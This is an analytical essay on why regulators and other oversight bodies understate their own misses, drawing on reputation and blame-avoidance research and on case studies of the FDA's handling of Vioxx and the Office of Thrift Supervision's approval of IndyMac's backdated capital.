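# Why oversight bodies understate their own failures, and how AI oversight could be built to report them

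## Why an overseer may hide what it missed

An oversight body is an organisation whose job is to check others. The most familiar kind is the regulator, a public agency such as a drug agency or banking supervisor that licenses companies, writes rules for them and punishes breaches. Inspectors visit a site or go through records and report what they find. Auditors examine a company's accounts or its compliance with a standard, and the company itself often pays them. Outside evaluators test a product for its maker or a government, as several institutes now do with artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

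All overseers miss things. A miss is a problem that an overseer was supposed to catch but either did not catch, or caught and did not act on. By this definition, a bank examiner who writes up a weakness and then does nothing about it for a year has missed it, just like an examiner who never saw it.

Outsiders rarely see an overseer's misses for themselves. The overseer holds the files and is often the only party that knows what it overlooked. But legislators, journalists and future employers judge the overseer and its staff by how well they catch problems, so the people who know most about a miss also have a reason to understate it. They can do so without lying by saying nothing, disclosing the miss after attention has moved on, calling the problem minor, or pointing to the company, another agency or the legislators who withheld money.

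### Reputation and blame

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter developed the theory of bureaucratic reputation largely from the history of American agencies. In this theory, an agency's reputation consists of the beliefs its audiences hold about its particular abilities and duties. In *Taking Stock*, a review of the field, Maor lists four things an audience may judge: whether the agency does its job, whether it protects the people it serves, whether it has the necessary skill, and whether it follows the rules. Few agencies can look good on all four, so they choose which to defend. Carpenter advises anyone puzzled by a regulator's conduct to "look at the audience, and look at the threats", and he has applied this advice to how an agency treats bad news about a drug it has already approved.

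Reputation is worth defending because it brings power. Bertelli and Busuioc (2020), in *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power*, argue that an agency with admirers among professional bodies, industry and the press gains authority beyond what the law gives it. Challenging the agency then becomes politically risky, and politicians monitor it less. Audiences may also credit it with expertise it does not have. If this is right, a well-regarded overseer has more to lose by admitting that it missed something, and fewer people check whether it did.

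A second body of research, on blame avoidance, owes much to the British political scientist Christopher Hood. *Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective*, by Hood, Jennings and Copeland, treats blame as a combination of two perceptions: that somebody could have avoided a harm, and that a particular person or body was responsible for it. An official under attack can dispute either. In what Hood calls a staged retreat, the official first denies the problem, which concedes the least because nobody can be responsible for an avoidable harm that didn't happen. When that denial is no longer believable, the official admits the problem but denies responsibility, and accepts responsibility only when no other defence is believable.

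The evidence for the sequence is mixed. Hood and colleagues studied 106 responses by four heads of government to personal scandals, including responses by Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, and found that the responses fitted the pattern "to some extent". *Testing times*, an earlier study of ministers facing blame for school examination failures in Scotland and England, also found only partial support for it. Both studies examined politicians defending themselves, so their findings may apply less well to an agency defending its inspections.

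Elston, Cooper and Bilous (2025), in *Blame games, problem denial, and relational distance*, examined 1,472 government responses to recommendations by the Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises spending for the British parliament. The government accepted 77% of the recommendations. The estimated chance of acceptance was 70% when the committee addressed the Treasury, the Cabinet Office or the prime minister's office, 11 percentage points lower than for the rest of government. Transcripts of 30 hearings suggest that this is because committee members regard the Treasury, itself a check on other departments' spending, as an ally and give it more room to disagree. Rejection is a rough measure of denial, since a department may reject a recommendation because it is a bad one. Still, the results suggest that an overseer on good terms with its own overseers can deny more problems.

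### Leaver's model of the regulator who fears complaint

Blame avoidance describes what officials do once criticism has arrived or is clearly coming. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007), the economist Clare Leaver asks how fear of criticism changes the decisions they make. She takes her title from a 1972 article by George Hilton, who used "minimal squawk" for regulators who pacify firms in the hope of a job. The regulator Leaver describes, by contrast, is public-spirited and takes no favours.

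The model has three players: a regulator, an electricity company and an evaluator, who represents the regulator's professional peers and future employers. The company's costs are equally likely to be low or high, and only the company knows which. The regulator can be tough and open a review that may cut the company's prices, or be generous and leave prices alone. The right choice is to be tough when costs are low and generous when they are high.

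Leaver divides regulators into two types, smart and dumb. Each regulator gets a private signal about the company's costs. A dumb regulator's signal is right more than half the time, and a smart regulator's is right more often still. The regulator knows her own type, but the company and the evaluator know only that the two types are equally common. The regulator wants to decide correctly and to have the evaluator think she is smart.

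The company first announces when it will "squawk", meaning publicise whether a decision was right or wrong. The regulator then sees her signal and decides, the company speaks up or stays silent as announced, and the evaluator revises his opinion of her. The company never prefers a tough decision to a generous one, so its best threat is to expose tough decisions that prove mistaken and keep quiet about generous ones.

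An example with made-up numbers shows why the threat works. Suppose a smart regulator's signal is right 90% of the time and a dumb one's 60%, and the evaluator expects both to follow their signals. The evaluator learns nothing from a generous decision, so he still puts the chance that the regulator is smart at 50%. He raises it to 60% if a tough decision proves right and lowers it to 20% if it proves wrong. If a dumb regulator's signal points to low costs and she is tough, she can expect him to put the chance at 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20%, or 44%, on average. She does better by being generous and keeping the 50%. A smart regulator with the same signal can expect 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20%, or 56%, from being tough, so she prefers to follow her signal.

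So the dumb regulator weighs her reputation against the satisfaction of making a right decision. With these numbers, her reputation matters more to her if being thought certainly smart, instead of certainly dumb, is worth more than about 3.3 right decisions. Even then she cannot always be generous, because if dumb regulators were never tough, a tough decision would prove a regulator smart, and every dumb regulator would want to make one. In equilibrium she sometimes follows her signal and is otherwise generous.

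The bias arises because the company reveals the quality of some decisions but not others. If it revealed the quality of every decision, or of none, both types of regulator would follow their signals. A generous decision when costs are low is a miss, because customers go on paying too much, and it is the only mistake that stays hidden. Leaver's regulator leans towards this error, so she never has to conceal anything afterwards.

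Capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it regulates instead of the public, also produces generous decisions, so leniency alone is not evidence for one theory over the other. Leaver distinguishes them by the effect of a regulator's term length. In her capture version, the company pays for leniency, and longer terms should mean fewer reviews because the two sides have time to build the trust that makes such deals easier. In the squawk version, a regulator with years left in the post thinks less about the next employer, so longer terms should mean more reviews, especially when costs are falling and a review is the right decision.

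She tested this on the commissions that regulate utilities in American states, using data on 99 privately owned electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Five of those states changed the length of their commissioners' terms in that period, and four ended with shorter terms. The share of companies facing a new review fell from 64% to 5% in those five states, and from 57% to 25% in states that kept terms of six years or more. The extra drop of 26 percentage points is significant only at the 10% level. Her regressions, which control for features of the companies, commissions and states, gave similar results. Moving from five-year to six-year terms raised the predicted chance of a review by 6 points on average. The increase was 12 points where costs had fallen most, and there was no increase where costs had risen most.

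Household prices were also lower by about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour for each extra year of term. Leaver estimates the saving at about $20 per household a year, but she bases this on consumption of about 30,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly three times what an American household uses, so the saving is probably closer to $7.

The results are stronger evidence against capture, at least the kind that long terms encourage, than they are for squawking. The yearbooks Leaver used do not consistently record whether the company or the commission asked for a review, so she had to count them all. Longer terms also give commissioners time to learn the job, which could produce more reviews even if fear of criticism played no part. She replies that reviews dropped as soon as states cut terms, when the commissioners had lost no experience, and that the link with falling costs grew stronger once she allowed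 for past caseload. She grants that both motives may exist and that companies may have found complaint cheaper than bribery.

### The disclosure choice

An overseer that already knows of a miss has a narrower decision to make: admit it or stay silent. A single inequality is enough to compare cases, though it is a deliberate simplification and none of the studies above uses it. Let q be the chance that somebody else exposes the miss, E the cost of exposure to the overseer, and A the cost of admitting it. The overseer admits the miss only if

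q × E > A

Suppose an overseer loses A = 10 if it admits a failure and E = 30 if it stays silent and is exposed, in whatever unit measures lost standing, budget and careers. If the probability of exposure, q, is 0.2, the expected loss from silence is 6, so the overseer does better by staying silent. If q is 0.5, the expected loss is 15, so it does better by admitting the failure. Admission becomes the better choice when q exceeds A/E, which is one third in this example.

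A reform can change any of the three quantities, which start here at q = 0.2, E = 30 and A = 10. A second, independent check might raise q to 0.5, which makes the expected loss from silence 15. Penalties for concealment might double E to 60, which makes the expected loss 12. Protection for staff who report their own errors might halve A to 5, which is less than the original expected loss of 6. Any one of these changes is enough to make admission the better choice. A reform can also take the decision away from the overseer, for instance through a law that requires someone else to open an inquiry after every failure above a certain size.

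Real cases are more complicated than the inequality. Harsh penalties tend to fall on honest mistakes too, which raises A along with E. An overseer also has some control over q, since it decides what to record. The official who makes the choice may expect to leave before anyone finds out, in which case E falls on a successor. The inequality also covers only misses the overseer knows about, and an overseer that never looks for its own misses has none to admit.

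*Breaking bad news without breaking trust* (Grimmelikhuijsen, De Vries and Zijlstra, 2018) measured some of A in practice. In June 2016 the AFM, which supervises Dutch financial markets, was about to announce an error in its own supervision. The researchers surveyed members of the agency's consumer panel five days before the announcement and again two days after it. In the second survey, some respondents read the press release and others read one of three news articles. Ratings of the agency's competence fell by 0.26 on a five-point scale among those who read the press release, hardly more than the 0.22 in a control group, many of whom had already seen the news. They fell by about 0.5 among those who read an article. Neither the release nor the articles significantly lowered ratings of the agency's honesty or goodwill.

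The announcement did the AFM little harm, and the press coverage that followed did more. An overseer deciding whether to admit a failure has to consider both. The panel was 81% male with an average age of 61, and one of the study's three authors works for the AFM. The study also did not include a case in which journalists found the error first, so it gives no estimate of E to compare with A.

Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025), in *Damage control*, showed 1,568 Danes press reports of failures by food, data protection and finance regulators. The regulator then either stayed silent or responded with an excuse, a justification, an apology or a promise of action. Silence generally did worse than replying, although the results varied with the regulator and the kind of failure. Justifications and plans for putting things right did most to restore trust, while accepting responsibility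 did not restore it. This weakens the hope that public opinion will reward candour, because a regulator can win back trust with a good explanation without quite admitting that the failure was its own.

### When regulators answer their critics

*Organizational Reputation, Regulatory Talk, and Strategic Silence* (Maor, Gilad and Ben-Nun Bloom, 2013) examined how Israel's banking regulator responded to judgments in the press from 1998 to 2009. The regulator tended to stay silent on matters where its reputation was strong or that lay outside its remit, and to reply on core tasks where its reputation was weaker or still forming. *Organizational Reputation, the Content of Public Allegations, and Regulatory Communication* (Gilad, Maor and Ben-Nun Bloom, 2015) found that the same regulator tended to deny claims that it was too strict. When critics called it too lenient, the complaint an overseer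 would face after missing something, it was readier to admit a problem but mostly blamed others, which is the middle stage of Hood's retreat.

BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, behaved similarly. In *Regulatory agencies, reputational threats, and communicative responses*, Bach, Jugl and colleagues found 710 articles that judged the agency in a leading German newspaper between 2002 and 2016. BaFin responded in 101, about 14%. The odds of a response were six times as high for negative articles as for positive ones. They were also higher when an article concerned BaFin's performance or its adherence to rules, where coverage was mostly hostile. They were not higher when it concerned the agency's expertise, where opinion was divided. Criticism from government and other public bodies also drew more replies.

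These patterns fit a concern for reputation, but they are limited evidence about hidden misses. Every one of these studies begins with an opinion already published, and a miss that nobody outside knows about produces no article to count. Silence is also ambiguous because, as Maor warns, an agency may keep quiet on politicians' orders.

### Other explanations for the same silence

An overseer might fail to report a miss to protect its reputation, but at least four other explanations should be considered in any particular case. The best known is capture. The overseer may also lack the staff or skill to notice what it missed. Bach and colleagues record that BaFin struggled for years to recruit qualified people, mainly because banks pay more. Hindsight can make a reasonable judgment look like a blunder, since people rate errors as more avoidable once they know the outcome. Finally, the law sometimes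 requires secrecy, and a supervisor who announces that a bank is weak may set off a run by depositors that brings down a bank that might have survived.

Records from before the failure became public are the best way to tell these apart, because later accounts come from people with something to defend.

| Explanation | What the overseer knew | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | It knew of the miss | Staff discussed how disclosure would look; the overseer conceded only what outsiders had already found, even where candour would not have hurt the company |
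| Capture | It knew, or chose not to look | Decisions favoured the company again and again, even at a cost to the overseer's own standing; money, jobs or close ties connected the two |
| Lack of staff or skill | It did not know | Vacancies, backlogs and unread files; misses of similar size at companies with no influence; prompt disclosure once somebody noticed |
| Hindsight | It had ambiguous signs | Many similar warnings had come to nothing; independent experts who see only the original file reach the same judgment |
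| Lawful secrecy | It knew of the problem | A specific law or danger; a confidential report to those entitled to one; publication after the danger had passed |

The rows overlap. Understaffing is a real cause of misses, but it is also a convenient excuse. The Danish experiment used blaming a lack of resources as an example of how an agency concedes a problem without taking responsibility for it. An agency's claim that it was understaffed therefore needs checking against budgets and vacancy lists from the time. Capture and concern for reputation can also combine, because a regulator that has been soft on a company for years would expose that softness by reporting the company's latest breach.

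Lawful secrecy is the hardest to judge from outside, because a regulator that stays silent for a good reason looks the same as one that stays silent for a bad reason. Timing helps to tell them apart. The danger of a bank run justifies withholding a bank's condition while depositors can still withdraw their money, but that justification is much weaker once the bank has closed or recovered. It is also a better reason to withhold the bank's condition than the supervisor's conduct. A supervisor that still withholds the record of its own decisions after the bank has closed needs another justification.

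## The FDA and Vioxx: judging a drug the agency had already approved

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell and monitors their safety once patients are taking them, so when an approved drug turns out to be dangerous, the agency has to judge its own earlier decision. This happened with Vioxx, a painkiller that the drug company Merck sold from May 1999 to September 2004 and that about 20 million people reportedly took. Merck withdrew Vioxx after one of its own trials showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Seven weeks later, a Senate committee asked why the FDA had not acted before Merck did.

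### Two offices and one decision-maker

In 2004 the FDA's drug centre had an Office of New Drugs, which reviewed applications and approved medicines, and an Office of Drug Safety, which looked for harm after a medicine went on sale. *Drug Safety* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the safety office could only advise. The Office of New Drugs decided what to do about a drug for as long as it stayed on the market. In the 2005 fiscal year the Office of New Drugs had 715 staff and spent $110.6 million, more than half of it from fees that drug companies pay to speed up reviews. The safety office had 106 staff and $26.9 million, and it and its predecessors had gone through eight directors in ten years.

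Usually the Office of New Drugs asked the safety office a question, and the safety office's staff searched reports of side effects from doctors, patients and companies and wrote up their findings. The main safety unit completed about 600 of these analyses in the 2004 fiscal year and started only 7% of them on its own initiative. Some of its staff told GAO that their work vanished into a "black hole". The safety office did not track its staff's recommendations or their outcomes, so it could not give GAO a summary of the safety actions they had proposed in 2004. Without such a record, nobody at the FDA could count the warnings the agency had not acted on.

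The agency as a whole also had limited power over a drug once it was on sale. It had to negotiate new label wording with the manufacturer, and with a few exceptions it could not order a new study. It could withdraw its approval, but this normally required a hearing, and it had used its emergency power to skip that hearing only once, in 1977. Manufacturers themselves withdrew all ten drugs that left the American market for safety reasons between 2000 and early 2006.

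### What the FDA knew, and when

Vioxx promised the same pain relief as older drugs such as naproxen with less damage to the stomach. Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford physician who testified to the Senate, had estimated with colleagues that stomach bleeding complications killed about 16,500 people a year. But the older drugs also stop blood platelets from clumping, as aspirin does, and Vioxx does not. By 1996, Merck's scientists were discussing whether patients on Vioxx would have more heart attacks than those on the older drugs. The Senate Finance Committee's hearing record, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), covers much of what followed.

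The FDA approved Vioxx after a six-month priority review. The agency's medical reviewer, Dr Villalba, had noticed that 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx (0.74%) had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 1 of 412 on a placebo (0.24%). The placebo group had only one event, so the difference could easily have been due to chance. She wrote that only a larger database could settle the question. Fewer than 800 patients had taken the usual doses for a year or more.

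Larger numbers came from VIGOR, a Merck trial in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took a high dose of Vioxx, 50 milligrams a day, and half took naproxen. The Vioxx patients had about five times as many heart attacks. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, calculated that giving 1,000 such patients Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year would lead to 24 fewer stomach and bowel events, about eight of them serious, and six more heart attacks. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the comparison group from heart attacks. Psaty found this hard to believe, since Merck's own scientists had expected the lack of an aspirin-like effect to raise the risk by only about a third.

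The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000 and put them to its outside advisers in February 2001, but the label did not change until April 2002. The new label advised against long-term use of the 50-milligram dose and placed the heart risk under "Precautions", although the FDA's cardiology reviewer had recommended the more prominent "Warnings" section. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, conceded to the senators that such changes normally take several months at most. She said the agency was collecting more data from Merck in the meantime. She also said the choice between the two sections mattered little because the agency planned to merge them.

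The FDA had challenged Merck's account in September 2001, when it sent the company a warning letter that called its claims of a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" for Vioxx "simply incomprehensible". The safety office also had no proof of harm that the approvers were ignoring. Its own staff concluded in a 2001 analysis that reports of heart problems among Vioxx users did not establish that the drug was the cause. Many users were elderly people with arthritis, among whom heart attacks are common anyway.

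### Graham's study and the FDA's reply

David Graham, the safety office's associate director for science, thought VIGOR had left open the most important question, which was whether Vioxx was safe at the dose most patients took, which was lower than the one tested. He and colleagues at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health plan, spent nearly three years studying patient records, with partial funding from the FDA. The study covered 1.39 million patients, including 26,748 who had taken Vioxx and 40,405 who had taken its rival Celebrex, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. Compared with Celebrex, Vioxx multiplied the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death by 3.7 at the high dose and by 1.5 at the lower dose.

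In August 2004 Graham showed his superiors a poster for a conference in France, which concluded that doctors should not prescribe the high dose of Vioxx. Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, called the response "explosive". The director of the Office of New Drugs suggested by email that Graham change the conclusion, because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. One manager in Graham's office wanted to bar him from presenting the poster. Graham told the senators that he softened the wording because he thought the data would otherwise never "see the light of day". At a meeting on 22 September, a manager asked why he had studied the question when the FDA had already changed the label, and another called the study "a scientific rumor".

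Merck withdrew the drug eight days later. Its APPROVe trial, which tested whether Vioxx could help people with benign growths in the colon, had found twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking 25 milligrams a day as among those taking a placebo. The difference appeared after about 18 months of treatment.

Kweder (2004), in *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*, gave the agency's side. Scientists in both offices had raised questions about the poster's methods, and the label already advised against using the high dose for more than five days, so a recommendation never to use it went beyond the evidence. She wrote that Graham revised his conclusions voluntarily. The scientific objections are reasonable, and the difference between "five days" and "never" is small. Graham answered that the label change had not reduced high-dose prescribing at all. The email, as he described it,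 is harder to defend because it cited the agency's existing policy as a reason to change a scientist's finding.

Kweder had a stronger case about the lower dose. Trials comparing Vioxx with a placebo in elderly people had shown no extra heart risk after 14 months, and a three-month trial in about 6,000 arthritis patients had produced very few heart problems. APPROVe was the first trial to show a clear difference in heart risk between Vioxx and a placebo. Singh complained that the new label included the reassuring heart data from the elderly patients but omitted that nearly twice as many of them had died on Vioxx as on the placebo. Even so, an honest reviewer could have doubted until September 2004 that the usual dose was dangerous.

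Kweder described the FDA too favorably in two passages of her statement. She wrote that the safety data at approval "did not show an increased risk of heart attack or stroke", but Villalba's review had recorded a threefold difference that was too uncertain to interpret. She also credited Merck's discovery to the FDA's "vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials". The agency had pressed Merck to monitor heart problems in its trials, but it had no general power to order a trial of a drug already on sale, and Merck ran APPROVe to find a new use for Vioxx.

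Other officials attacked Graham himself. On the eve of the hearing, the acting head of the FDA called him a maverick who had not followed agency protocols, although Graham's immediate supervisor had praised the study as excellent. FDA managers had also made anonymous calls to a group that protects whistleblowers to try to discredit him, according to a *Washington Post* story relayed in California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*.

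### How many people Vioxx harmed

Graham's study report estimated that there were nearly 28,000 additional heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He told the Senate that this was far too low and that the likely range was 88,000 to 139,000, with 30% to 40% of the victims dying. He reached the higher range by applying the risks seen in VIGOR and APPROVe to the population that took Vioxx over five years. The cardiologist Eric Topol had published an estimate of up to 160,000, which included strokes.

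Estimates like these generally use a simple formula:

extra cases = patient-years of use × usual yearly rate × (relative risk − 1)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that patients use a drug for a million patient-years and that 1% of them would have a heart attack each year without it, or 10,000 heart attacks in total. A relative risk of 1.5 adds 5,000 heart attacks, and a relative risk of 2 adds 10,000. A fairly small disagreement about the relative risk can therefore double the estimated number of heart attacks the drug caused.

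This explains only part of the gap between Graham's figures. If the 28,000 estimate used his own study's risks, replacing 1.5 with the 2 from APPROVe and 3.7 with the 5 from VIGOR would at most double it, to about 56,000. The higher range must also depend on other assumptions that his testimony does not set out, perhaps about how often Vioxx users would have had heart attacks anyway.

Kweder told the senators that "these are not real deaths" but estimates from a mathematical model, and that the same share of patients had died in both groups of VIGOR. She added that in Graham's own study, the usual dose of Vioxx looked about as risky as naproxen and another common painkiller. Her first objection is weak, because nobody can say which heart attacks Vioxx caused, but the same is true of lung cancers and smoking. Her other points do count against the highest estimates. So does the late appearance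 of the risk in APPROVe, since many patients will have stopped taking Vioxx before 18 months. On the other hand, Merck's early trials excluded people with recent heart disease, while 42% of Vioxx users in one later study had a history of major heart disease. Psaty, who had no financial interest in the matter, said that tens of thousands of patients may have suffered harm, and the evidence supports that better than any exact figure.

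### Carpenter's explanation and its rivals

After Vioxx, Carpenter (2006) applied his theory of agency reputation to drug safety in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation*. The FDA's reputation depends on being seen to protect patients, which it does mainly by deciding which drugs reach the market. When the agency withdraws a drug, it tells the public that approving the drug was a mistake. Carpenter argues that the office that approved a drug therefore has the least reason to re-examine it, yet the law left that office in charge of doing so. He calls this a conflict of interest as powerful as industry money.

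He also admits the claim is "certainly difficult to prove". His main evidence is that insiders have described the same reluctance for decades. In 1963 an FDA medical reviewer, John Nestor, told Congress that colleagues met any reappraisal of past decisions with indifference or hostility. Graham said in 2004 that reviewers regard a drug they have approved as their own child. Both men were in open dispute with the agency, so their accounts alone cannot prove the claim.

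The FDA's weak legal powers explain some of the same facts. Companies had made 1,191 commitments to study their drugs after approval, and by September 2004 they had not started 68% of them. The FDA could not fine them. Its only options were to suspend a drug's approval, which would also harm patients, or to do nothing. An agency with so little leverage would take a long time to agree on a new label with Merck even if it did not care about its reputation. But the FDA could let a scientist present a poster without anyone's permission, so the events of August and September 2004 are better evidence for Carpenter's argument than the two-year wait for the label.

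Graham's third explanation concerned standards of proof. The Office of New Drugs approved a drug only when tests showed with 95% confidence that it worked, which protects patients from useless medicines. It then applied the same test to harm, so a drug counted as safe until somebody proved with 95% confidence that it was not. He compared this to leaving the umbrella at home when the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain. A significance test does not measure the probability that a drug is dangerous, but his point about the burden of proof holds. Reviewers who believed in this standard could have sincerely dismissed his study.

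The evidence that drug companies had captured the FDA is weaker. Charles Grassley, who chaired the hearing, called the agency's relationship with them "far too cozy", and minutes from October 2004 recorded a plan for Merck to critique Graham's unpublished paper in a call with the agency. But the FDA had sent Merck a blunt warning letter in 2001. Kweder replied that companies had withdrawn a steady 2.7% of approved drugs for decades, before and after industry fees began in 1992. That figure offers limited reassurance, because an agency that resisted withdrawals would also have a low withdrawal rate.

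GAO also looked at other drugs, with mixed findings. In February 2004 the FDA stopped a safety office epidemiologist from presenting his finding that antidepressants were linked to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children, because it wanted outside experts to recheck the cases first. By October it had asked for boxed warnings, the most serious kind, and the directors of the drug centre and the Office of New Drugs later told GAO that restricting him had been a mistake. The approving division also kept safety staff from presenting their case against Arava, an arthritis drug they wanted off the market, but in that case the safety office's own managers disagreed with their staff. The Office of New Drugs took about five months to accept that the painkiller Bextra needed a boxed warning for severe skin reactions. In 2005 the FDA asked the manufacturer to withdraw Bextra, although the agency's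 outside advisers had recommended keeping it on the market. Approvers can therefore change their minds, though Congress was scrutinising the FDA by 2005.

### The argument that the FDA is too cautious

Many critics accuse the FDA of the opposite fault. In *Gatekeeping Drugs* (2025), the legal scholar Simon describes a continuing split between public-health scholars, who want a strong gatekeeper, and pro-market scholars, who see high standards of evidence as a threat to health. The case for the pro-market view is that a patient injured by an approved drug can be identified and may sue, while a patient who dies waiting for a useful drug to be approved may never have heard of it. An official who fears blame will therefore ask for another trial.

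This is compatible with Carpenter's argument, because it concerns a different decision. Fear of blame could make an agency slow to approve a drug, since officials can avoid blame by waiting, and also slow to withdraw it, since admitting that the approval was a mistake would bring the blame sooner.

Vioxx also shows that harm from an approved drug can be hard to see. Doctors notice when a healthy patient's liver fails, but a heart attack in an elderly person with arthritis does not seem unusual, and only a large comparison can reveal that there are too many of them. The chance of exposure in the disclosure choice was therefore low until the APPROVe results came out. Even conspicuous harm did not guarantee a quick withdrawal. Rezulin, a diabetes drug that caused acute liver failure, left the British market in December 1997 but stayed on the American one until March 2000.

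The FDA does not appear to have been too cautious with Vioxx. It took six months to approve the drug, even though Vioxx relieved pain no better than the roughly 30 similar drugs on sale and the agency reviewer's question about heart attacks was still open. One drug cannot show whether the agency is too strict in general. Psaty thought the FDA could no longer rely on Europe to discover side effects, because the share of new drugs that reached American patients first had risen from about 2% early in the 1990s to more than 60% by the end of the decade.

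### The reforms of 2006 and 2007

GAO urged Congress to consider giving the FDA more power to require studies of drugs already on sale. It recommended that the agency track safety problems until they were resolved, finish a policy on major safety decisions that had been in draft for several years, settle when safety staff could speak at advisory meetings, and improve how it resolved disputes. The FDA had set up a trial procedure for dissenting staff in November 2004, but nobody had used it by February 2006. GAO suspected that staff might not see the procedure as independent, because the head of the drug centre helped choose which disputes to hear. The FDA called GAO's conclusions reasonable and did not comment on the recommendations.

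The FDA had meanwhile asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, to study the whole system. The institute's 2006 report, *The Future of Drug Safety*, made 25 recommendations. One, described in a National Academies slide presentation, was to put a member of the safety office on every team reviewing a new drug and to give that office and the office that reviews new drugs joint authority over safety action after approval. The committee did not review in depth how the FDA had handled particular drugs, so its report does not settle the disagreement between Graham and Kweder.

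Graham, Psaty and Singh had all asked for a stronger reform, a safety body independent of the office that approves drugs, much as the United States separates the investigation of air crashes from the regulation of airlines. Kweder herself told the senators she had no objection. Grassley and Senator Christopher Dodd proposed a separate centre inside the FDA in a January 2007 bill, but Congress did not adopt it. The committee had preferred to keep approval and monitoring together so that the same people would weigh a drug's benefits and risks throughout its life. It said a separate centre might become necessary if its reforms fell short, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Reforms Not Enough To Fix Problems, IoM Committee Says*.

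There is a good argument for the committee's choice of joint teams. Withdrawing a drug harms the patients it was helping, and a body that answers only for side effects would be blamed for every injury and get no credit for relief. It might be as biased towards withdrawal as the approvers are against it. But as Graham had pointed out two years earlier, safety staff who help to approve a drug share responsibility for it, so they too have a decision to defend.

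Publishing more data would have let outsiders check both offices. Singh believed that independent scientists might have spotted the early signals if the data behind the approval had been public. Patient Care reported that the institute asked the FDA to post its complete review files for new drugs and that the agency flatly refused. The agency said that several other proposals, including a two-year ban on advertising new drugs to consumers, were not addressed to the FDA.

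In September 2007, Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which gave the agency new authority and more money for drug safety, according to a later summary by HHS, the FDA's parent department. The FDA can now order label changes instead of negotiating them, and require trials after approval. *Drug Kingpin*, a critical review in Issues in Science and Technology of Carpenter's book on the FDA, cites these powers as proof that the agency has grown stronger. The Act also introduced fines for companies that do not comply.

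These changes do much more to address the gatekeeping problem Carpenter described than the reputational one. The Act left approval and monitoring in the same drug centre, under the same director. Under the Act, though, if the FDA again took almost two years to put a known heart risk on a label, it could no longer blame the manufacturer for refusing to agree.

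## IndyMac in 2008: a bank regulator that helped hide a weakness

FDA managers resisted bad news about a drug they had approved. In May 2008 an official at another American regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), went further. He let IndyMac, a failing bank and mortgage lender in Pasadena, California, enter money in its accounts for a quarter that had ended almost six weeks before the money arrived. The entry kept the bank's reported capital above a legal threshold. IndyMac failed two months later, at an estimated cost of $10.7 billion to the fund that insures American bank deposits.

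### Why a ratio of 10% mattered

The OTS was a Treasury bureau that supervised more than 800 thrifts, which are savings banks that lend mainly to home buyers. Those thrifts funded the OTS through fees, so a large thrift was a large source of income. Thorson (2010), the Treasury's inspector general, told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson* that one thrift, Washington Mutual, had supplied as much as 15% of the OTS's revenue between 2003 and 2008. The inspector general audits the Treasury from inside and reports to its head and to Congress.

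A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Supervisors compare it with the bank's assets, counting safer assets at less than their full value:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

A well-secured home loan, for instance, counts at half its value. A thrift with $200 million of such loans and $10 million of capital therefore has a ratio of 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. If it writes off $1 million of loans, the ratio drops to about 9%.

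A thrift needed a capital ratio of at least 10% to count as "well capitalized". Below that, it needed permission to take brokered deposits from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the deposit insurance fund. Brokers collect these deposits from investors and place them with whichever banks pay the most interest, and a bank can lose them as quickly as it gained them.

IndyMac depended heavily on brokered deposits. With only 33 branches, it had few ordinary depositors, but its assets had grown from about $5 billion in 2000 to more than $30 billion, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009). It made mortgages, often without checking the borrower's income, and sold them to investors. When investors stopped buying such loans in 2007, IndyMac was left with nearly $11 billion of them, and its brokered deposits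 rose from $1.5 billion in August 2007 to $6.9 billion in March 2008.

### The $18 million

While reviewing IndyMac's accounts for the quarter that ended on 31 March 2008, the bank's auditor, Ernst & Young, proposed several corrections that spring. Together with earlier corrections that IndyMac had not recorded, these would have taken the bank's capital ratio below 10%. American Banker's *OTS Official Suspended for IndyMac Backdating* puts the ratio at 9.98% without the extra money.

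The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) describes a conference call on 9 May between IndyMac's chief executive, an Ernst & Young partner and Darrel Dochow, the OTS's regional director for the West. The chief executive asked whether IndyMac could count new money from its parent company as if it had arrived by 31 March, and Dochow agreed. The parent paid in $50 million that day. IndyMac booked $18 million of it, the amount it needed to stay well capitalized, to the first quarter. The parent's board had intended all of the money for the second quarter.

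Accounting rules allow a thrift to count a payment from its parent before the cash arrives only if the parent has signed a binding promise to pay before the quarter ends. IndyMac had no such promise, and Dochow approved the entry without asking for any documents. In September 2008, an OTS deputy director told the inspector general's staff he had heard that a promise existed. In October, after his staff had looked for it, he reported that there was none.

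The parent had about $18.3 million in cash on 31 March, so it could have paid in time. But the bank's need for the money emerged only when its auditor, Ernst & Young, proposed its corrections. Ernst & Young would not have signed off on the accounts that IndyMac had to file by 15 May without those corrections or the money to offset them. The OTS approved the backdated payment without checking anything. Ernst & Young officials later said they had never seen a backdated payment before and had accepted this one only because the OTS approved it.

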